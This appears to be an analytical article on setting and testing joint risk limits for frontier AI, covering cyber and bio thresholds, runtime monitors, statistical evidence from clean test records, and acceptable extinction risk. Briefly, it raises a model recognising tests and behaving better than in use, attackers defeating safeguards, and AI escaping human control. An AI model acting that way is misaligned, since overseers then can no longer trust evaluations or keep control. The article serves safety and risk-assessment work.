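The proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. A model needs extra safeguards once it completes even one full attack on the simulated network while processing at most 100 million tokens (fragments of text). No model released before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI applied its "High" cyber safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, and a minimum threshold shared by both companies would have covered it too, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

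The dollar calculation would have required action earlier. It gives $49.9 billion of added harm even for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because the estimates for mass attacks and fraud don't depend on that test. A company could therefore be below the trigger while its model's added harm was about 50 times the $1 billion reference.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. It gives no such protection, because the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, meets this requirement whenever a model succeeds at least once. The number of attempts matters more. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would cross the threshold 40% of the time in 10 attempts and 92% of the time in 50. They want the number of attempts fixed in advance but don't specify it.

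### A year's losses and a single incident

SB 53's limit of $1 billion applies to a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. The phishing figure represents 1.9 million thefts of $10,000 each, all far below the legal limit. The baseline also includes spending on defence, which isn't property damage. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

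Their inputs also give a rough estimate of how likely AI is to cause an extra billion-dollar incident, which is the probability a joint target would limit. The average success costs at least $1 billion in only two of the ten pathways: disruption of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and national-scale attacks ($10 billion). AI adds about 0.0026 successes a year across these two pathways combined, or one every 380 years.

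That would be the answer if every incident cost the average for its pathway. But AI also adds about one successful attack on a supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. If a tenth of those cost more than $1 billion, the chance of an extra billion-dollar incident would rise to about 1 in 27 a year, but the expected harm would stay the same. So an estimate of expected harm can't show whether a developer meets a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

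### Asking experts

Anterola and colleagues say that structured expert estimates should eventually replace their own assumptions. The method comes from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the 2025 scores for company frameworks. An early trial, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked results on one AI test to one factor in a cyberattack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole scenarios. Analysts break each scenario into factors and estimate how large the risk would be if no AI were involved. Experts then judge how each factor would change if an AI could solve increasingly difficult test tasks, and a simulation combines their answers.

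In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. They invited 43 experts, and the nine who took part worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and revise them after a group discussion. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values.

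The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the AI in question became more capable. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

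Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts furthest from the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges.

For the other eight scenarios, they used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. If two quantities that are each 70% too low are multiplied, the product is too low by a factor of 11. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

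In two of the eight scenarios, AI appeared to make attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' ranges being narrower than the baseline's. They advise against using any of the numbers for decisions yet.

The nine scenarios don't add up to a total for cyberattack either, even though all nine are measured in dollars. Murray and colleagues defined each scenario narrowly to make it easier to estimate, and nobody knows how much of the total risk the nine cover. The ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly damage. Being 90% sure that the average exceeds $1 billion is different from expecting a billion-dollar loss in 90% of years, because the average could come from a $100 billion disaster once a century.

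### No figure for biological weapons

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties instead of dollars. They couldn't fill in its values because sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times to provide data on the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. Experts can offer judgements, but nobody can check them against past attacks.

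Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. An attacker would have to succeed at every stage, from planning to release. AI already helps considerably with the stages that depend on information, but much less with those that require materials and practical skill. If one unavoidable stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however much AI helps with the rest. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, is accepted across companies and still is hard enough to distinguish the best models.

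Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with one model's help as without it, and 1.97 times as high with a later model, just below the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

Anterola and colleagues describe a possible future threshold that would apply if, at the 90th percentile of simulated estimates, AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two. But a ratio doesn't measure how large the risk is. Doubling a chance of 1 in a million adds far less risk than doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

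### A speed limit for automated research

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues set its threshold on the rate of progress. A company crosses it if AI makes its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score.

Mythos Preview scored 161, and an Anthropic model released 134 days earlier scored 145. Anthropic's scores therefore rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. This was 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well below the limit of five times.

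The threshold is meant to reconcile two company definitions. OpenAI's requires progress at five times the normal speed for "several months", and Anthropic's requires double the normal speed, which the paper takes to mean over a year. Three months at five times the normal speed and a year at double speed each produce one extra year of progress.

The two definitions match only at those durations. A company that improved at four times the normal speed for a whole year would gain three extra years of progress but never cross the common threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its own threshold, so a company can cross its own threshold without crossing the common one. Anterola and colleagues intend the common threshold as a minimum that companies may tighten. The common threshold also lags, because the score measures how fast the company improved before its newest model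 was available to help with research.

### Three results that can't be added

| Area | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Dollars of expected harm per year | $67.9 billion with public access |
| Biological weapons | Expected casualties | None |
| Automated AI research | Speed relative to the earlier trend | 2.7 times |

No joint target can cover these three results. Even if a regulator put a dollar value on each life, there would be no casualty estimate to convert. Research speed cannot be converted to dollars at all, and its effects belong inside the estimates for the other dangers. In the cyber calculation, for example, faster research would make the success rate against large companies rise from 20% to 60% sooner, and that rise adds $12 billion a year.

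A joint target would need one definition of catastrophe for every area, such as SB 53's, and an estimate of how likely each route is to cause it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), comes closer to this. It adapts methods from nuclear power and aviation, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Assessors look systematically for hazards in a system's abilities, knowledge and access, and in the areas of life it could affect. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, then rate its severity and likelihood in broad bands. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that the ability exists, that someone then misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm.

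Bands are imprecise, but they put every hazard on the same scale and make the total easy to limit. If each band covers a tenfold range, up to ten hazards in the same band have a combined probability at most one band higher. A regulator could therefore keep the total for up to ten hazards below 1% by requiring each to be below 0.1%. With four hazards, this is stricter than splitting the 1% equally into limits of 0.25%, but assessors would only have to choose the right band.

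### What risk modellers think is missing

In September 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without justification. But an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think the AI's chance of success at each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If the steps are independent, the attack has a 3% chance of success on average. If the AI is either good at all five or bad at all five, the average is 16%. The SaferAI method captures some of this dependence by keeping each expert's estimates together in the simulation, so an expert who expects the AI to be very capable at one step can apply that view to the others.

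Assuming independence is hard to avoid because the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models would help while the data are so poor.

They also thought that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because analysts can model only some of the ways things could go wrong. If a lower bound exceeds a joint target, the developer has failed to meet the target, but a lower bound below the target doesn't show that the developer has met it. The $67.9 billion estimate is harder to use because it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. It omits AI-assisted defence, which would reduce it, and attacks launched at machine speed, which would increase it.

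Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions. Even if the models produce different damage estimates, the same safeguard may reduce damage most in each of them. That would help a developer decide how to spend its safety budget, but it wouldn't show whether the total damage was acceptable. They also want evaluators who are independent of the developers, and legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith before a fix exists.

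The hardest problem is validating the risk models. Researchers can check flood models against past floods, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the catastrophes that would test them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the parts of a model that can be tested. For example, researchers could give novices a hacking task with and without an AI's help, then compare the difference in results with the model's prediction for that step.

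## A deployed AI system: showing by test that several limits hold together

Developers can test a finished AI system, as well as the risk models behind it, to try to show that it meets a joint target while people are using it. The number of trials needed depends mainly on how small the limits are and whether one trial can reveal several kinds of failure.

### Three components over a year

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) design a monitor for AI systems already in use. It observes only what a system receives and does, and uses this to estimate the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. If one of these seems too risky, the monitor can restrict it, for example by removing a data source or switching to a safer model.

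Each component has a budget, stated as expected harm. Let Rⱼₖ be the risk from component j at time step k, and Bⱼ its budget. The joint target is then

P(Rⱼₖ ≤ Bⱼ for all three components and all T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

The simplest version of the guarantee gives each of the 3T requirements an equal share of the allowed failure probability, δ/(3T). With δ at 1% and daily steps for a year, each share is 0.01 ÷ 1,095, or about 9 in a million. The guarantee limits the chance that a component exceeds its budget, not the chance of a catastrophe, which could also happen while every component is within budget.

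The guarantee follows from the union bound, but it relies on demanding assumptions. The monitor must estimate the probability of each violation, and no estimate may fall below the true probability by more than a known calibration error. Each estimate plus that error must fit within the share, so the error must be smaller than 9 in a million. The monitor must also always have a restriction available that lowers the estimate enough. Banerjee and Raju, who have not yet tested the design experimentally, say that developers would have to establish these conditions for each system.

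Their worked example can't fill that gap. A clinician asks an AI assistant about taking two medicines together, and it answers confidently, without a source, that no special review is needed. The monitor had given such answers a 4% chance. It now rates the data risk at 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3, and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives another confident answer. The forecast rating then falls to 0.02. Banerjee and Raju made up these numbers to illustrate the steps, and say the example isn't evidence of effectiveness. The rating also measures something different from the violation probability in the guarantee, so a forecast of 0.02 doesn't show that this probability is below 9 in a million.

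Dividing δ among days is also very cautious. Banerjee and Raju assume that component risks change slowly, so a violation would probably last for some time. If violations lasted 30 days on average, the sum of the daily probabilities would count each one about 30 times, so a sum of 1% would mean only about a 0.03% chance of any violation. Unequal shares can reduce the effect of this caution, as they do for vehicles, but they would still add up to 1% and ignore the overlap between days.

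### What a clean record shows

Checking a probability as small as 9 in a million takes a great many trials. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance is down to 5%, a clean record lets testers rule out a risk of p or more with 95% confidence. The number of trials required is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

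*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula as a stopping rule and warns that zero observed failures don't prove zero risk. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), for example, a program that translates plain language into a formal engineering language passed all 604 test cases. This shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on similar cases is below about 0.5%.

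For a limit of 9 in a million, testers would need about 330,000 trials without a failure. If each trial were a day of operation, one system would take 900 years. Running 900 copies for a year would give the same evidence only if the copies failed independently, which is unlikely if they all use the same model.

The same problem affects shorter tests. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 slight variations on each of 100 prompts, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests clearing stored results and randomizing prompts to make repeated answers more independent.

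A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 trials that allows no failures would reject a system with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 about 26% of the time. If testers decided in advance to allow one failure, they would need about 4,740 trials, but the same system would pass 92% of the time.

### Testing four hazards against one total

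Suppose a developer wants to show that four hazards have a total probability below 1 in 1,000 per trial. If the developer divides this limit equally, it must show that each hazard's probability is below 1 in 4,000. If it also splits the permitted 5% chance of error equally, each test must reach 98.75% confidence. That takes ln(80) × 4,000, or about 17,500, trials per hazard in which the hazard never occurs.

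The developer doesn't need to split the confidence among the four tests if it will release the system only when all of them pass. If the total were above 1 in 1,000, at least one hazard would exceed its share, and the test for that hazard would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Not splitting the confidence lowers the requirement to about 12,000 trials per hazard. This rule is known as an intersection–union test, and *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) applies it to model upgrades. The new model replaces the old one only if it passes on every category of task.

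If only the total matters, far fewer trials are enough. With n independent trials for each hazard, the chance of seeing no failures at all is about

e^(−n × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄))

The chance of seeing no failures depends only on the sum of the four probabilities, so 3,000 clean trials per hazard would show that the sum is below 1 in 1,000. If every trial could expose all four hazards, 3,000 trials in total would be enough.

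| What the developer tests | Trials per hazard | Total trials | Chance that a system ten times safer than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each share, with confidence split | 17,500 | 70,000 | 17% |
| Each share, and all must pass | 12,000 | 48,000 | 30% |
| The total, with separate trials | 3,000 | 12,000 | 74% |
| The total, with shared trials | 3,000 | 3,000 | 74% |

The last column assumes a total risk of 1 in 10,000, split equally among the four hazards. The larger tests also show that each hazard is within its own share. A developer with only a joint target doesn't need to show this, and doing so would require many more trials and raise the chance of rejecting a safe system.

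The hazard with the fewest trials determines what the developer can claim about the total risk. If a system has no failures in 10,000 trials for cyberattack and 500 for biological attack, all the risk could still lie in biological attack, so the developer can claim only that the total is below about 0.6%.

Splitting the risk limit adds many more trials than splitting the permitted chance of error. Dividing the risk limit by four quadruples the number of trials, but dividing the chance of error by four raises it by only 46%, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of that chance. CENTRY divides the risk limit by 1,095, which is why checking its shares would take so many trials.

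Whether one trial can expose every hazard depends on the test. A conversation sampled from ordinary use could reveal any kind of failure, but a sample of 3,000 might include nobody asking about dangerous pathogens. The sample would still put an upper bound on the risk per conversation, but would reveal very little about what happens when someone does ask. An expert who spends a day trying to get help with a weapon tests that hazard much better, but probably learns nothing about manipulation.

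*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a shared test of about 700,000 samples that also looks for types of failure nobody had listed. If no new type appears ten or more times, one can conclude that none occurs more often than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that there are at most ten new types and that reviewers find every type that appears at least ten times.

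### Choosing settings without being misled by luck

Developers usually try many versions of a safeguard before choosing one, which gives an unsafe version more chances to pass by luck. If a developer tests 20 unsafe filter settings, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ for k settings tested at error level δ.

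*Learn then Test* (2021) set out a widely used remedy. For each setting, the developer calculates how likely test results at least this good would be if the setting broke the limit. A correction for the number of settings keeps the chance of approving any unsafe one below δ, so the developer can choose the most useful approved setting. With δ at 5% and 20 settings, Bonferroni allocation requires each setting to pass at an error level of 0.25%, which takes about twice as many trials without a failure as a single test at 5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) builds on the method to choose instructions for an AI model that screens for attacks and leaks of sensitive information.

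A system that runs indefinitely needs repeated tests, and equal shares of the permitted error would shrink toward zero as the number of tests grows. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) instead makes the share for period j proportional to 1/j². The first period gets 61% of the permitted error and the tenth gets 0.6%, and the shares never total more than the permitted error. With a permitted error of 5%, a zero-failure test in the tenth period would need only 2.3 times as many trials as one in the first.

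*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) also divides the permitted error among successive tests, so its guarantee covers all moments together. Some other methods guarantee only an average over time, so several safe months could offset a dangerous week.

### Two experiments with language models

In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) control several risks by passing each answer through a series of filters. In their experiment, one filter scored violence, weapons and self-harm, another scored non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and a third scored the model's uncertainty. If any score exceeded its threshold, the system refused to respond. They set the thresholds on 500 examples, tested them on another 500, and averaged the results over ten random splits. All three risks stayed close to their budgets, and the method did better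 on their measure of helpfulness than *Learn then Test* with Bonferroni allocation.

However, their budgets limit the loss from the refusals each filter causes, not the number of harmful answers that get past it, so a stricter filter uses more of its budget. The guarantee can help a company avoid refusing too often, but it doesn't show that a joint safety target holds.

In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit wrong answers directly. Their system uses three models. It sends each question to the cheapest first and moves to a more expensive one if that model isn't confident enough. The system accepts at most one model's answer per question, so the total probability of accepting a wrong answer is exactly the sum of the probabilities at each stage. They divide the total error budget among the stages and test each stage separately.

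A stage that accepts m wrong answers in n test questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its share of the total budget. A stage that accepts no wrong answers therefore still fails if its share is below 1/(n + 1). The three stages were tested on 318, 318 and 384 questions, so the system could not meet a total budget below about 0.9%, however good the models were.

The table compares results on 300 multiple-choice exam questions, with a total error budget of 45%. Costs are relative to those of a simpler method of choosing between the models.

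| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model alone | 25.3% | 74.7% | 0.66 |
| Three models, one limit on the total | 18.0% | 82.0% | 1.20 |
| Three models, a share for each | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1.29 |
| Most expensive model alone | 11.7% | 88.3% | 3.14 |

Dividing the budget reduced wrong answers by 1.3 percentage points compared with a single limit, a difference of four questions out of 300 that could easily be chance. Even the cheapest model made far fewer errors on this test than the 45% budget allowed. Sun and colleagues reported this budget because both methods passed with it on all three question sets, and they note that the guarantee doesn't cover a budget chosen after seeing which ones pass.

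Their measure of risk also leaves out some wrong answers. If no model is confident enough, the system returns the most confident answer anyway but doesn't count it as accepted. In one variant, the system answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and accepted wrong answers to 9.3%, so the other 4% were wrong but didn't count towards the budget.

The guarantee is weaker than 95% confidence, because it limits the average risk over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including those in which the system fails the test and is not deployed. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the rule requires 999 clean trials instead of 3,000. A system with twice the permitted risk would pass the test about 14% of the time.

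### From test failures to catastrophes

Testers cannot run 3,000 biological attacks, so they count failures that could precede one, such as a model giving useful instructions for making a weapon. Experts then usually have to estimate how often such failures would lead to a catastrophe. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) acknowledges a related weakness in its certificates, which limit how often errors happen but treat a minor factual mistake the same as a catastrophic one.

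Breaking an attack into stages can make small probabilities easier to test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this idea, called multilevel splitting, to work from 1951. To show that a three-stage attack has less than a 1 in a million chance of success, testers could show that each stage succeeds less than 1 time in 100 among attackers who reach it. They could do this with 300 trials of each stage, or 900 in total, with no successes, instead of 3 million trials of the whole attack. But they would have to start the later trials from realistic situations, with attackers as capable as those who would really get that far. They also couldn't use this shortcut if the AI already made one of the stages easy.

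The person or program that counts failures can miss some. If an AI judge overlooks half of them, 3,000 trials with no reported failures show only that the true rate is below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares an AI judge's decisions with a sample of labels known to be correct, which lets testers allow for the judge's errors.

Taking more samples may not reveal rare failures either. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), well-trained models give harmful answers so rarely that plain sampling often finds none. The paper describes a way to steer a model towards these answers, which gives a more informative lower bound on the risk. This bound can prove that a model breaks a limit, but not that it meets one.

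### When use differs from the test

A test with no failures is evidence only about situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real requests come from people trying to defeat the safeguards, and they succeed 20% of the time. These attempts alone would cause failures in 1 of every 500 requests, even if a test on ordinary requests had shown a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Attackers can also search for failures. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. After a success, the attacker can reuse the same wording and share it, so the 1 in 1,000 figure no longer applies.

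*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can turn low-probability failures into "eventual certainties". To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion conversations, a developer would have to limit the risk per conversation to about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this by sampling would take 300 billion trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of conversations the 1% limit covers.

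A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because such a model could pass any number of them and still behave badly in use. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. Monitoring actual use avoids this problem, but it reveals failures only after they happen, and much of the earlier record becomes irrelevant when the model is replaced.

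## How much total risk is acceptable, and who may use it

Someone must choose a joint target before tests and risk models can show whether a developer meets it. The figures in the earlier AI examples, such as 1% a year, were only illustrations. One real proposal would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a billion, while by one calculation, people alive today would gain, on average, from a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Much of the difference comes from whose lives and which benefits each one includes.

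### Three ways to choose a number

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries have mainly used three methods to decide how much risk is acceptable: looking at the risks people already accept, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits.

Some have looked at ordinary activities such as driving to judge how much risk is acceptable. Suppose people accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of dying on the road. An AI system with the same yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk. Expected deaths would also be equal, at about 830,000 a year if all 8.3 billion people drove. But road deaths leave survivors who can compensate families and build safer roads. Drivers also choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI.

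The most common way to set a limit on total risk is to copy one from another industry. Many regulators limit the risk of death for any one person to 1 in a million a year. Applied to extinction, that limit would also cap the total probability of extinction, because everyone would die in the same event. Limits on accidents that kill many people vary much more, so a regulator who copies one has to decide which industry to copy. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

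Some of these rules give absurd results for extinction. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is a yearly probability of

10⁻⁵ ÷ N²

For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion. For the whole world population, the limit would be about 1 in 70 billion trillion. Nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit, so applying the rule to AI would amount to a ban.

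Koessler and colleagues think that AI may require a systematic weighing of costs and benefits, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits. Maritime regulators have tried this by using aviation revenue to estimate how much benefit should justify one death, then applying the same ratio to shipping. For AI, revenue would miss much of the benefit, such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option against many possible futures. It could help a regulator choose between releasing and delaying a model, but it wouldn't by itself produce a risk limit.

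### Tegmark's calculation and Russell's limit

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers to calculate the risk before they release an extremely powerful system. His precedent is the first nuclear test in 1945, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton put the chance of that at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, according to dev.ua. Tegmark and three of his students propose an equivalent for AI called the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark himself calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

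The Compton constant is an estimate, so someone would still have to decide what value is acceptable. It covers only loss of control of a single system. If a regulator adopted Compton's 1 in 3 million as the limit for each system, a hundred systems could have a combined risk of 1 in 30,000, before counting any other hazard.

Compton could also rely on known physics, but there is no comparable theory of how an AI might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A company could find an expert to support almost any value. Publishing the calculation would at least let outsiders see its assumptions.

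In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a limit on extinction risk. He argues that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

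That ratio implies a current extinction risk of about 0.1% a year. Some people in the industry think it is higher. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. That is about 1% a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

Russell's starting point is much stricter than the NRC's working limit for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. If that limit were made 10 to 100 times stricter, as he does with his own figure, the limit for extinction risk would be 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year. The factor of 10 to 100 is also a judgement, since extinction would kill over 8 million times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact factor, because a risk of 1% a year would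 be a thousand times higher than even the loosest of these limits, 1 in 100,000.

Russell has also asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", as he told NDTV. Those would be individual targets rather than a joint target.

### Accepting more risk for larger benefits

A limit copied from nuclear power doesn't account for how much larger the benefits of AI might be. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modelled a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarizes his result: how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

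A simpler gamble shows why. Suppose AI will either kill everyone or permanently multiply income by k, and a year of life at today's income is worth six times that income. If welfare today is 6, the highest acceptable risk is

1 − 6 ÷ (welfare after the increase)

If each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the new level is 6 + ln k. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it is 7 − 1/k.

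| Effect of each doubling of income | Highest acceptable risk if income rises tenfold | If it rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same welfare as the last | 28% | 54% |
| Adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% |

In the second row, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1 in 7. Jones found that the planner would tolerate much more total risk if AI also lowered death rates.

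*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. If that is right, developers allowed to choose the total risk themselves would set it too high, even if they feared dying in the catastrophe.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on extinction risk, concentrates on longer lives. Russell and others have compared the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeded, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone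 with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing immediate launch with never launching. Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk, although people would die of other causes in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die each year before a launch. If research cut the AI risk by a tenth each year, launching once it had fallen to about 19% would maximize average life expectancy. If research halved the risk each year, the best time to launch would be when it reached about 3%. In his more detailed models, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most from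 studying the finished system.

These calculations count only people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, and he appears to have written in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't endorse this present-only standpoint overall. Suppose the aim were instead to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and something other than AI had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If research cut the AI risk by a tenth each year, the best time to launch would be when that risk had fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that would take almost 30 years, compared with less than one year to reach 19%.

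In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that even among people alive today, most would reject a substantial chance of everyone dying in return for a life of 1,000 years. He also criticises Bostrom's analysis for leaving out concern for future generations and for not discussing consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

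His earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your two closest relatives. The benefit is so small that refusing is easy, so the example doesn't show that people should refuse the same risk in exchange for centuries of life. But the driver asks for the passengers' consent before taking the risk, as a surgeon asks for a patient's.

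People would also have reason to disagree about how much total risk to accept. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 5 years left would gain on average at any risk below 80%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25%.

Surveys about the likelihood of catastrophe can't settle how much risk is acceptable, because they don't measure how much people would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may be less willing to accept it than someone who puts it at 50%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, though people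 who attend such an event aren't representative of the public.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about limits. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set limits alone, but they did not agree on how to justify a particular limit.

### Dividing the total among developers and years

Suppose an authority chose a joint target of 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole industry. With five developers and four hazards, equal shares would be

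1/10,000 ÷ (5 × 4) = 5 in a million a year

for each hazard at each developer. A developer with four models in use would have to keep each hazard to 1.25 in a million per model. Nobody could confirm such shares from experience. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 5 in a million a year would take about 600,000 independent years without a catastrophe.

The risk also accumulates. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.1% over a decade, 1% over a century and 10% over a thousand years. To keep the chance to 0.1% over a century, the authority would have to lower the yearly target to 1 in 100,000 and each share to 1 in 2 million.

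Harm may come long after the decision that caused it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month limit would fit companies' business cycles, but they note that developing a biological weapon could take several years. If a limit covered only harm within 12 months of a model's release, a later attack wouldn't count towards anyone's share. The authority could instead count all of a model's future risk in the year of release. A developer that published a model's weights would use up more of its share, because it couldn't withdraw the model later.

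New developers raise the total risk if each one gets the same fixed limit. At 20 in a million each, five developers together reach 1 in 10,000, and twenty reach 4 in 10,000, even if all of them comply. The authority would have to shrink existing shares or keep some of the risk budget in reserve to stop the total from rising. It would also need a rule for companies that split, since a developer that became two companies could otherwise claim two shares.

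A single country can't control the whole total either, because models developed elsewhere can cause harm within its borders.

### Who gets how much

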